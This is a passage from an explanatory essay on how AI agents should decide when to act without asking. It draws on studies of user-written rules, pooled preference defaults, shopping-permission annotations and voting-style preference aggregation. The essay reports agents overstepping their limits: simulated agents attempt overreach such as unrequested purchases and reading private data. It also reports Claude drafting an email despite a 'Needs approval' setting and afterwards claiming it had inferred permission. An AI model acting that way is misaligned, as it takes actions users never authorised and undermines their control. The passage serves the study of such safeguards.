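In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't work and that auto mode is better. But he objects that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially about hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads. He would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. That approach depends less on predicting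 what a user would approve, but an agent without access to her email can't send the contract.

### From code to email

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and Team plans. The apps include Cowork, an agent for office work that can use a person's email and files. Many Cowork users aren't programmers and may approve actions they never requested. Anthropic says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the approval rates and the tester study come only from coding.

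Anthropic acknowledges in its February study that people can test and review code before releasing it, so a coding agent's mistakes are unusually easy to catch before they do harm. Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from other companies' use of its models. Coding records therefore contain relatively little evidence about the actions for which a personal agent most needs a good default.

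These apps still have some fixed rules. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Cowork must get explicit permission before permanently deleting files, and users can make it ask every time it uses a particular tool, such as one that sends email. For the browser version, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the actions Claude may not take at all. Claude also needs explicit permission before entering sensitive information into a website.

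Anthropic advises people to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider switching to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. A new user has to know this before her agent emails a contract to her client. If the agent picks the wrong client's address, a check for irreversible or unauthorised actions may let the email through, because she asked for it and the recipient looks plausible.

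## When users write the rules themselves

A company could ask a new user for rules on the first day instead of guessing her wishes from other people's records. She might let the agent file email without checking, have it ask before spending money, and forbid it to open her bank account. Many products already offer something like this. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) audited the documentation of 30 AI assistants and agent platforms. A setting that lets users require approval before an agent acts was relevant to 28 of them, and 19 offered it.

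### Why ask the user

The main argument for stated rules is consent. Kochar and colleagues hold that an agent should have no power to express preferences on a user's behalf. In their scheme, users sort tasks into tiers, for example by how sensitive the data is or whether the action can be undone, and choose the tiers in which the agent may act alone. If a user has stated no preference, the agent must ask. If she isn't there to answer, it leaves the decision for her or doesn't act. A default that let an agent buy a non-refundable ticket because most other users had approved one would break this rule. Claude Code's auto mode also breaks it, and Kochar and colleagues list that mode among the controls that fall short of their standard.

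Stated rules are also easier to understand than predictions. A user who has written "never delete anything" knows what she has asked for, but she would learn very little from a collaborative filter's score of 0.32. And the company can apply her rule from the first day, because it doesn't need data on other users' refusals.

This clarity depends on the product following its settings. Michael and Roesner found that Claude's chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. Users also often can't tell what the default rule is. In the audit by Kochar and colleagues, only 40% of the settings had documentation that stated the default.

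### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether stated rules protect people better. The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. The agent took 18 actions, 11 of which the tasks required. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach.

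One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, a language model that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of consequence:

| Category | Required actions | Overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Spend money | Book a $35 airport ride | Add $12 travel insurance; buy a $25 lounge pass |
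| Send or publish information | Reply to a dinner host; message a roommate; send a colleague a meeting invitation | Call the airport to confirm the flight; post publicly about the trip |
| Delete something | Bin a promotional email; delete a duplicate itinerary | Permanently delete an old work timesheet |
| Access private information | None | Read bank transactions; read private messages |

The other five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories. For the group with its own rules, the agent carried them out without asking.

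| Result | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent on decisions | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than people with the automated reviewer. Only the 20.1-point difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group.

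Only 16 of the 35 people in the own-rules group were randomly assigned to it. Yan recruited the other 19 later for that group. Without those 19, the gap with per-action approval was 25.0 points, so the late recruits don't explain the gap, though 16 people is a small sample.

A user may welcome an action she didn't ask for, so overreach isn't always wrong. Of the people who decided on every action by hand, 88% let the agent call the airport, and presumably few of them minded. But when asked about the other six overreaching actions, people with their own rules said yes 61% of the time, compared with 32% for the group that decided by hand.

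Some of these approvals contradicted what the same people had said earlier. Before the simulated day, Yan asked everyone about two examples from each category. People in the own-rules group later got 56 prompts about overreach they had said should never happen, and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may not have thought very hard about the prompt.

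The users' rules were less useful than the fall in prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 suggests. Five of the 7.1 eliminated prompts concerned actions outside the four categories, which the agent would have carried out whatever the user had chosen. The rules removed only about two of the other 13 of the original 18 prompts.

The rules didn't reliably save time either. Participants spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and 31 seconds writing the rules, about 13 seconds less in total than with per-action approval. The adjusted difference could plausibly range from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the savings to grow with use, since people write the rules only once. That is probably right, but most of the savings would come from skipping prompts about harmless actions such as travel-time lookups, and a product can skip those without any rules from the user.

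### Most people chose "ask"

The 35 people in the own-rules group wrote 140 rules, and 114 of them were "ask". The table breaks down the choices. Except for private information, the split between "never" and "allow" is calculated from Yan's totals.

| Category | Ask | Never | Allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Send or publish information | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| Delete something | 29 | 1 | 5 |
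| Access private information | 23 | 10 | 2 |

An "ask" rule leaves the decision until the agent tries to act. The agent attempted 245 overreaching actions in this group, seven for each person. The "never" rules stopped 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Those approvals accounted for most of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

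The approval rate was high partly because the people most opposed to an action had often chosen "never", and so didn't see a prompt about it. This can't explain the whole difference between the groups, because even counting the attempts that "never" rules stopped, 60% of the overreach went ahead in the own-rules group and 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Approval by habit, as in Claude Code, is also unlikely to explain it, because the own-rules group saw fewer prompts. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already been careful enough, but Yan didn't ask them for their reasons.

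The agent ended up doing what participants had earlier said they wanted about 74% of the time with the automated reviewer, and no more often with self-written rules. Participants also felt about equally in control in all three groups, so users of a real product might not notice that their rules were protecting them poorly.

### What a copied default would have done

Private information is the clearest case. Both actions in this category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all 70 attempts across the 35 people without stopping anything the tasks required. Instead, 36 went ahead, 32 because someone approved a prompt and four because of an "allow" rule.

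Suppose a company had set the default for new users from these 35 people's rules. The most common choice was "ask", so the agent would ask every new user before reading their bank transactions or messages. If 35 new users approved as often as the people who had chosen "ask" (32 times out of 46), about 49 of the 70 attempts would succeed. If they approved as often as the people who decided everything by hand (24 out of 68), about 25 would. For ten people in 35, the default would also replace a firm refusal with a question they might answer carelessly.

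Copying the most common choice in the other three categories would again make "ask" the default. A new user would then get 13 prompts in the day. At the same two approval rates, between 2.8 and 4.7 of the seven overreaching actions would go ahead.

The company could instead ignore the "ask" rules and copy whichever firm answer is more common. For private information that gives "never", by ten votes to two, which works perfectly here. For deletion it gives "allow", by five votes to one, so the agent would permanently delete every new user's old timesheet. For spending it gives "never", by three votes to one, so nobody would get the airport ride they had asked for. In Wu and colleagues' data, leaving out the people who wanted to be asked also often changed the most common answer.

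The automated reviewer distinguished overreach from acceptable actions better because it could compare each action with the user's request. It judged each of the 18 actions once, before the study began, and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. A person therefore approved every overreaching action that went ahead in that group. Blocking those ten actions instead of asking about them would have stopped all the overreach, but also the airport ride and two harmless deletions. Seven scripted actions are too few to estimate how often such a reviewer would fail.

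### When "ask" is the sensible choice

Participants wrote their rules without knowing what the agent would do. Outside this simulated day, a "never" rule can block tasks the user wants done. Someone who forbids her agent to read private messages can't have it find the address a friend sent her last week. If it can't look at her bank account, it can't check whether a refund has arrived.

The reasoning behind the rule for when to ask can be extended to all three choices. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unwanted look at private data costs the user $50, being refused a useful one costs her $10, and a prompt costs 50 cents. Let p be the share of the agent's attempts that she doesn't want. People in the own-rules group turned down 14 of their 46 private-data prompts, so suppose that a prompt stops 30% of the unwanted attempts. The average cost per attempt is then:

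- allow: $50 × p
- never: $10 × (1 − p)
- ask: $0.50 + $50 × 0.7 × p

In the simulated day, every attempt was overreach, so p was 1. "Never" then costs nothing, "ask" costs $35.50 and "allow" costs $50. If one attempt in ten is unwanted, "ask" is cheapest at $4, while "allow" costs $5 and "never" costs $9. With these figures, "ask" is the best rule when p is between about 3% and 21%. If users turned down 65% of unwanted attempts, as people asked to approve every action did for private data, the range would be about 1.5% to 35%.

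Many people also seem to want to make the final decision for its own sake. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. In written answers, participants were often happy for an agent to do much of the work as long as they stayed involved or made the final decision. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than health or professional ones. Like Wu and colleagues' participants, they were reacting to written scenarios.

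People may also choose "ask" because a category is broad. Someone who wants the agent to delete junk mail but not old records can't express that with one rule about deletion. In 66 of the 140 cases, Yan's participants had given different answers to the two earlier examples from a category, and they chose "ask" in 53 of those cases. Breadth doesn't fully explain the choice, though, because in another 22 cases people had given the same firm answer to both examples and still chose "ask" in ten.

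### Narrower rules

The obvious remedy is a more specific rule, such as one that lets the agent message a roommate but requires it to ask before messaging anyone new. Yan suggests that an agent could propose such a rule after a user has repeatedly approved messages to the same person, and let her confirm it. For actions that can be undone, the agent could show a short countdown during which she can cancel.

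Generalising from a few decisions also has risks. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* describes Janus as a framework for exploring how users can take part in managing permissions. Janus includes an assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

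Software must also recognise which actions a rule covers. In the simulated day, Yan had categorised each action by hand. For real tools, Yan built a classifier that reads a tool's name and description, and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. Even with such a firm rule, the classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and it stopped 4% of those it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The test didn't include tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

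A new user has no repeated approvals from which to build a narrow rule. The company could use other people's records to suggest one, such as that the agent never post publicly about her travels unless she asks it to. She would still have to agree, which would preserve some of the consent that Kochar and colleagues want. But users of the phone assistants accepted most recommendations, so many new users would probably accept whatever rule the company suggested.

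## A shopping study in which other people's limits predicted poorly

A company can show users example purchases and infer their limits from their answers, instead of asking them to write rules. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tried this with fashion and hotel bookings in *Preference Is Not Permission*. They predicted each person's answers from that person's other answers and, separately, from everyone else's. The predictions from everyone else's answers were much less accurate, which is the clearest evidence so far that one user's limits may not suit another.

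The title refers to the difference between liking an item and wanting an agent to buy it without asking first. Someone who hates narrow shoes may be delighted that her agent has found discounted wide ones. She may still want to see them before it buys them if the sale is final or no review mentions the width.

### The cases and the answers

Shimizu and colleagues built 180 fashion cases and 90 hotel cases. Each described a shopper with a recurring concern, such as fit or a quiet room, and something the agent could buy. In the base case, every factor favoured buying. The researchers changed one factor at a time, or occasionally several, and kept the product and the request the same.

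Fifteen annotators read the cases as though they were the shopper and chose the most the agent could do without asking: "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". One member of the research team answered all 270 cases and the other 14 annotators answered 60 each, so every case had four or five answers.

| Change from the base case | Pairs of annotators who gave the same answer |
|---|---|
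| The sale was final | 71% |
| Product information was missing or contradictory | 56% |
| Stock was low | 55% |
| None | 55% |
| The price was higher or lower, but within the shopper's limit | 39% |
| The price was suspiciously low and the seller had no ratings | 35% |
| The item was a poor match for the shopper's taste | 34% |

If the annotators had picked among the three answers at random, about 33% of pairs would have matched. They did little better than chance on suspicious bargains and poor taste matches. Across all cases, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was about 0.25.

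Many annotators wanted to be consulted even when nothing was wrong. In the 63 answers to the base cases, annotators let the agent buy automatically 26 times, asked it to confirm first 33 times and told it not to buy four times.

### Predicting one person's limits

Shimizu and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each annotator's own answers and tested it on held-out answers from the same person. These models were right 55% to 93% of the time, with a median of about 72%. Models of the same kind fitted to the other annotators' answers were right only 30% to 68% of the time, and they did worst for people whose answers were unusual. They were less accurate despite being fitted to far more data, about 1,050 answers for most annotators compared with fewer than 60 of the person's own.

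The gap was smaller when the model predicted only whether the agent could buy automatically. A model based on the other annotators was right 71% of the time, but always guessing each person's most common answer would have scored 68%. A partial-pooling model, which started from the other annotators' pattern and adjusted it to the person's own answers, reached 82%.

Even the partial-pooling model often overstepped. On average, the person had allowed only 63% of the purchases it would have made automatically. The person would have approved some of the rest if asked, since "confirm first" isn't a refusal, but the agent would have skipped a question the person wanted.

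Learning a personal limit also takes time. In a separate test using only people's own answers, median accuracy on automatic purchases reached 79% after 30 to 40 answers. A user whose agent buys two things a week would need 15 to 20 weeks to give that many. The model also received labelled factors, such as "final sale", which a working agent would have to extract from a web page.

Limits learned for clothes may not apply to hotels either. The researchers could test this only on the team member who had answered every case. A model of that person's answers was right 83% to 91% of the time when trained and tested on the same domain. When trained on one domain and tested on the other, it was right 31% to 32% of the time, no better than guessing among three answers. Annotators as a group let the agent book 50% of the hotels automatically but buy only 25% of the fashion items, so greater overall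 caution about fashion may explain part of the failure.

### A shared floor and a personal line

One simple check did help consistently. Shimizu and colleagues had 16 AI models act as shopping agents under instructions that ranged from cautious to permissive. Under the most permissive instruction, which told the agent to buy the best match and not to bother checking, the models bought in about 40% of cases where product information was missing or contradictory.

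The researchers added a second, cheaper model that read only the shopper's concern and the product information. If the information didn't settle the concern, the agent had to confirm before buying. With this check, none of the 16 models bought automatically on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, the agents asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 if they had confirmed every purchase. A separate model was necessary because the agents' own assessments of the evidence would have caught only 60% of the automatic purchases on weak evidence.

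Shimizu and colleagues therefore suggest two layers. The first would be a minimum check on product evidence, applied to every user from the first day. On top of that, each user would have a personal limit, which would take weeks to learn from their own answers.

The evidence for the floor is weaker than the figures of 181 and 657 suggest. The researchers wrote the check before they collected any annotators' answers, so it isn't an example of a rule learned from other users. They also wrote the product descriptions it used, and they tested it on recorded decisions instead of in a live shop. Some of the 476 avoided questions were needed, because even in the base cases, where the evidence was good, 59% of answers withheld permission to buy automatically.

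Other people's answers could improve this floor. Most annotators wanted the agent to confirm before a final sale, but the product-evidence check doesn't cover whether an item is returnable. Under the most permissive instruction, the models held back from only 17% of final-sale fashion purchases and 10% of non-refundable hotel bookings. A company with pooled records would have noticed that most people agreed about final sales and could have made confirmation the default for them, though it would have found no such agreement about suspicious bargains.

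The models almost never bought an item that cost 20% more than the shopper's stated limit, even under permissive instructions. The rule "never exceed the user's limit" therefore works for everyone, although each user has to supply their own limit.

The researchers converted each annotator's fitted model into a short card of readable rules, such as confirming first when an item isn't returnable, and gave it to the agents. The cards reduced the rate of unauthorised purchases by an average of 35 percentage points, with the largest drop for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, from 74% to 20%. But the agents also failed to make 36% of the purchases that people had allowed, up from 15%. The researchers tested the cards on the same cases they had derived them from, so results on new purchases would probably be worse. Still, a user could correct a draft card more easily than she could write rules from scratch,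 as Yan's participants had to.

### Role-play, a small sample and no repeats

The annotators were role-playing, so no one could lose money, and the history on the card belonged to someone else. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews experiments in which people took fewer risks with real money than in hypothetical choices, and underestimated how cautious they would be. Real shoppers might therefore want more questions than these annotators did, though they might also tire of answering them.

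The 15 annotators came from the researchers' own professional and academic network. Two of them are also authors of the paper and gave 30% of the answers, though neither had seen any results at the time. Excluding their answers lowered alpha from 0.25 to 0.23. The small sample matters more than their participation, because a person with unusual limits had only 14 others who might have shared them. A company with 100,000 users might find thousands who share them, so the study is evidence against a single pooled model but not against matching people to similar users.

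Nobody answered the same case twice, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement came from differences between people and how much from individuals being inconsistent. If a person asked whether an agent may buy an item gives her usual answer 85% of the time, her answers on two occasions would match only 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. A model that always predicted her usual answer would be right only 85% of the time. Shimizu and colleagues reply that people's answers could be predicted from their other answers, which wouldn't be possible if the differences were pure noise. They're right, but this shows only that some of the differences are real.

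Research on risk suggests that a repeat test would be worthwhile. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. Reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, averaged an estimated 0.61 when people described their own willingness to take risks, but 0.25 when researchers inferred it from tasks such as choosing between gambles. The shopping cases look more like the gambles. Different measures also agreed poorly with one another, so a company shouldn't assume that someone who is cautious in one test will be cautious in another.

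### How partial pooling works

Partial pooling gives the population's pattern a fixed weight, as though the new user had already made a certain number of decisions. Suppose users object to 20% of the calendar entries their agents make, and the company treats this as worth ten decisions, two of them objections. A new user then objects to three of her first four entries. Her estimated objection rate is

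(2 + 3) / (10 + 4) = 5/14, or about 36%.

Her own record alone would give 75%, which is too much to conclude from four decisions, and the population alone would give 20%. Asking about a calendar entry is worthwhile above about 28%, so the agent would make entries without asking at first but would now start to ask.

The right weight depends on how much users differ. If their true objection rates have mean m and variance v, and follow a beta distribution (a standard choice for rates between 0 and 1), the population's pattern is worth

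m(1 − m) / v − 1 decisions.

The table shows the estimate for the same new user under three assumptions about how widely other users' rates vary around the 20% average.

| Standard deviation of users' rates | Weight of the population | After 3 objections in 4 | After 30 objections in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percentage points | 100 decisions | 22% | 36% |
| 12 percentage points | 10 decisions | 36% | 64% |
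| 23 percentage points | 2 decisions | 57% | 72% |

The more users differ, the faster the agent should move from the population's limits to the individual's. When users are much alike, a new user's unusual early behavior is probably due to chance, and the agent should barely change its estimate. The shopping study suggests giving the population a large weight for final sales and a small one for suspicious bargains and matters of taste, so using one weight for every kind of action would be wrong for some of them.

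Full versions of the method also use correlations between preferences. The hierarchical Bayes model that *Agentic-Priors* includes as a benchmark estimates how much weight other users give each feature of a choice on average, and how those weights vary together. It uses both estimates as the starting point for each new user. If people who dislike unrated sellers also tend to dislike final sales, one objection to an unrated seller raises the estimate of how much the new user dislikes both.

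*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such connections to predict how people wanted an AI to answer questions, for example how much detail to give. The system learned the connections from other users' complete profiles. It then asked a new user five questions, choosing each based on the earlier answers, and predicted the preferences it hadn't asked about. Its answers matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system that had learned what to ask by trial and error. This is evidence that the statistical method works, but the users were simulated and the worst outcome was an unhelpful answer, so it doesn't show that permissions follow equally regular patterns.

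Starting from the average can also hide what is unusual about a person. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that works out what someone values. The system asks its first questions without using population data, so that they don't focus on what matters to the average user. An agent that must act on the first day can't ignore the population this way, but it could use some early questions to look for uncommon preferences.

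### When an early question pays for itself

If the agent makes calendar entries without asking, it learns about objections only when the user deletes or changes one. It would learn sooner by asking. At a 20% objection rate, asking saves an expected 0.2 × $2 × 0.9 = 36 cents and costs 50 cents, so the user loses 14 cents on that entry. If the answer also improves later decisions by 5 cents each, the gain exceeds that loss after three decisions.

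Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, tested this reasoning on simulated users of a web agent. Across 20 tasks, 34.4% of the missing preferences that were worth asking about and within the agent's limits on asking were worthwhile only because they would be used repeatedly. An agent that considered only the current task learned 5.1% of these preferences, while one that also considered future uses learned 80.3%. However, asking about every unknown preference left users worse off than asking nothing. The first few questions an agent asks a new user should therefore concern actions it will often repeat, such as accepting meetings.

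### Adding a personal score to a default

Partial pooling estimates how likely a user is to object, and the agent still has to choose an action. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, built a small statistical model that sits outside the main AI model and makes this choice. It gives each possible action a score:

score = default score − cost + personal residual

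The default score and the cost are fixed in advance. The model learns only the residual, which is how far this user departs from the default. For example, after costs, booking a flight directly might have a default score of 0.6, and checking with the user first might have 0.5. If the user reacts badly to direct bookings and well to checks, the residual for checking might rise to 0.2. Checking then scores 0.7, so the agent checks first.

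The model first estimates the residual from what the user says at set-up, and can revise it from her later reactions. While the estimate is uncertain, the model draws a random value from the plausible range each time it chooses, which makes it try options whose value it doesn't yet know. This is a reasonable way to learn how long someone likes answers to be, but a very bad way to learn whether she minds unapproved bank transfers, because the agent could make one in order to find out.

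Jin and colleagues therefore exclude permissions and mandatory confirmations from what the model learns. The surrounding system first removes any action that violates them, and the model scores only the remaining actions. Giving a forbidden action a large penalty wouldn't be enough, because a random draw of the residual could outweigh it. If the penalty were 1 point and the residual had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of draws would cancel the penalty. The floor in the shopping study could work the same way, with a final sale always requiring confirmation no matter how many the user had approved before.

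The researchers tested the method on simulated customer-service tasks, with artificial users who preferred either concise or fuller answers. The match with the preferred length was 0.28 higher than for the unmodified agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, with no clear change in how often the agent completed the task. Most of this gain came from the starting information. Removing it lowered the match by 0.163, while switching off later learning lowered it by only 0.024. A good starting default may therefore matter more than rapid learning, at least over the 20 practice tasks in each test.

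The method builds a separate model for each user without pooling their records, and the designers set the default score. A company could instead calculate that score from other users' approvals and objections, then adjust it for each user. Jin and colleagues didn't test this approach or any preferences about permissions.

### Same odds, different tolerance for risk

Even a perfect estimate of how likely someone is to object isn't enough to decide whether to ask them. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners who both like one restaurant more than twice as much as another. Both know they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the restaurant they prefer and are certain to get one at the other. Only one of them takes the chance. They agree on the odds and on how much they would enjoy each meal, but differ in how they weigh a bad outcome against a good one.

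The same can happen with a purchase. Rosa and Tom each use an agent that is about to buy a $400 coat in a final sale. In each case, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the coat is wrong and the $400 is lost. Asking first costs 50 cents and catches the mistake eight times in ten.

Tom weighs losses by their probability. Going ahead has an expected cost of 0.001 × $400, or 40 cents. Asking costs 50 cents plus 0.0002 × $400, or 58 cents in all, so his agent should buy the coat without asking.

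Rosa gives more weight to the worst outcome. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility represents this by shrinking the probability of doing better than the worst case. One simple version squares that probability. If the agent goes ahead, Rosa's chance of avoiding the loss is 0.999, so the loss gets a weight of 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002, and going ahead is as bad for her as losing 80 cents. If the agent asks, her chance of avoiding the loss is 0.9998, so the weight falls to 1 − 0.9998², or about 0.0004, which comes to 16 cents. Adding 50 cents for the question brings the total to 66 cents, so asking is better for her.

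For rare losses, squaring roughly doubles the weight of the loss, which halves the objection rate at which asking becomes worthwhile. For the emailed contract, the break-even rate would fall from one in 320 to about one in 640.

Rosa and Tom would each approve about 999 in 1,000 such purchases, so their approval records would look the same and collaborative filtering would treat them as similar users. Their answers would differ only if they could say "confirm first" as well as yes or no, which is a good reason to record that answer.

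Under Buchak's Risk Principle, if the company doesn't know a user's risk tolerance, it should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A cautious investment agent, for example, can cost its user a lot of money over time. The objection is weaker when the agent only asks a question, because the user can still say yes. It still applies when delay matters, as when a coat sells out before the user answers.

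An agent that uses the plain formula, which weighs losses by their probability, probably asks too seldom for most people. Clatterbuck and colleagues review lottery experiments by Holt and Laury in which 56% to 81% of participants avoided risk, depending on the conditions, and 6% to 15% sought it. The agent could start with the population's average level of caution and adjust it for each user.

To find out how a particular user differs, Clatterbuck and colleagues favour a simple method in which the company asks her how willing she is to take risks, from 0 to 10, and assigns her to one of a few broad classes whose limits the developers have set. In figures from Bagaïni and colleagues, such a question was also more reliable than a series of imaginary gambles. The agent can then adjust separately for each area of life, since someone who arrives late at airports may still be careful with her pension.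 In a German survey that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, people's willingness to take risks in one area correlated at about 0.5 with their willingness in another.

### Why the data-sharing study looked more encouraging

The filter in the study by Wu and colleagues predicted permission decisions with 83.3% accuracy using other people's choices, along with each person's own earlier decisions to find similar people. This seems to conflict with the shopping study, but the pooled model there treated the other annotators as one group and had no data about the person whose answers it was predicting, which is closer to the situation on a new user's first day.

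Wu and colleagues also dropped every "ask me next time" answer, which can change the result a lot. In the shopping study, 33 of the 63 base-case answers were "confirm first". If the shopping study had also dropped these, 26 of the remaining 30 answers (87%) would let the agent buy automatically, and buying automatically would look like a safe default. With them included, the share is 41%, and under that default the agent would buy without asking most people the question they wanted.

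The subject matter may explain some of the rest. Wu and colleagues found that about 70% of pairs of participants made similar choices on at least 60% of the types of data both had considered. For 46.3% of participants, the share of requests they allowed also varied little between areas as different as entertainment and finance. The single annotator whose limits for clothes didn't carry over to hotels may therefore be unusual, or buying may depend more on the details of each case than sharing data does.

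A larger shopping study could separate these explanations. It would need to include thousands of users and keep the "confirm first" answers. The researchers would hide all of a new person's answers, predict them from the population's, and then reveal them one at a time to see when similar users' answers began to predict the remaining ones better than the population average did.

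## How pooled preferences override a minority

The pooled models in the shopping study did worst for people whose answers were unusual. More data from other users wouldn't necessarily help these people, because a common way of training AI on people's choices combines them much as an election combines votes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for the kind of preference model companies use to train chatbots.

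To train such a model, a company shows people pairs of options and records which one they choose. The model scores each option and calculates the chance that someone picks option a over option b as 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of a − score of b))), the same form as the halting formula. The model has no information about what made people choose differently, such as their income or who else might read their email. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information hidden context.

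### The Borda count

They proved that a model trained in this way ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule. For each option, the count takes the share of people who would choose it over each alternative and averages those shares:

Borda count of a = Σ p(a, b) / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of options, p(a, b) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a to b, and the sum covers every option b other than a. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a model that can give any option any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. An agent's logs are further from them because the agent decides when to ask.

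With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote. Suppose 80% of users would approve an action, and the other 20% would object and lose 50 units of utility if the agent went ahead. Asking first takes 1 unit from every user but always prevents the larger loss. "Go ahead" beats "ask first" by 80 to 20, so the model gives it the higher score. But going ahead has an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10 units per user, ten times the loss from asking. Asking is worthwhile if more than 2% of users would object, but it wins the vote only if more than 50% would.

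With three options, the count can also go against the majority. Suppose 60% of users rank "go ahead" first, "ask first" second and "never do it" last. The other 40% want the agent to do the task but check with them, so they rank "ask first" first, "never do it" second and "go ahead" last.

| Option | Preferred to "go ahead" | Preferred to "ask first" | Preferred to "never do it" | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
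| Go ahead | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ask first | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Never do it | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Under the Borda count, "ask first" wins, although most people prefer "go ahead" to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the method's known failures. If the company left "never do it" out of the choices, "go ahead" would win, so the default would depend on which options the company included.

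People can also manipulate the count. If slightly more than a third of the majority falsely ranked "never do it" above "ask first", the count for "ask first" would drop below 60% and "go ahead" would win. Users of a real agent have less reason to do this, because if they refuse an action they want, they don't get it.

The learned scores rank options by their average value to users if hidden context affects every option in the same way, as random noise would. Permissions don't meet this condition. In the 80/20 example, going ahead causes no loss for some people and a loss of 50 for others, while asking causes a loss of 1 for everyone.

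### What choices leave out

A better algorithm can't fully solve this problem, because a choice between two options doesn't show how much the person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always rank options by their average value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can cost. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

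(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

where β again measures how reliably people pick the better option, and benefits range from 0 to 1. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method could deliver only about 40% of the achievable benefit. The bound rises with β because mistakes are informative: people who care little between two options often pick the worse one, while perfectly consistent choices show only the order. For large β, the standard training method has at least about twice the distortion of the best one.

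These results apply to systems that turn choices directly into a ranking. A company could use refusals only to estimate p in its rule for when to ask, and estimate the loss L separately. This would protect the minority only if L included their losses. Suppose that, of 100 users, 19 would lose 2 and one would lose 1,000. If the company sets L to the typical loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the agent goes ahead. The true expected loss is about 10.4, and one user accounts for nearly all of it.

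### Who the minority may be

Most users might reasonably let an agent give their address to a delivery company or share their calendar with family, but either could be dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner. People with little money may also need the agent to ask more often, since a $40 purchase that a typical user would barely notice could leave them unable to pay a bill.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The preference model therefore learns to leave them out, which slightly helps most users but badly harms the students who need the grants.

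A cautious majority can cause harm too. Suppose 80% of users like to be asked and would each lose 1 unit if the agent didn't ask. The other 20% would approve every time and would each lose 10 units if it did ask, perhaps because they use a screen reader or a switch device and need much longer to deal with a pop-up. A majority vote would make the agent ask, but the average loss per user is 2 units if it asks (0.2 × 10) and 0.8 if it doesn't (0.8 × 1).

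There is little direct evidence about how pooled defaults affect any of these groups. Researchers who test remedies have mostly defined minorities by their tastes, such as a preference for short answers. A questionnaire might not identify the people at risk, just as it would not have identified the worst-predicted users in the study by Wu and colleagues.

### Predicting a distribution

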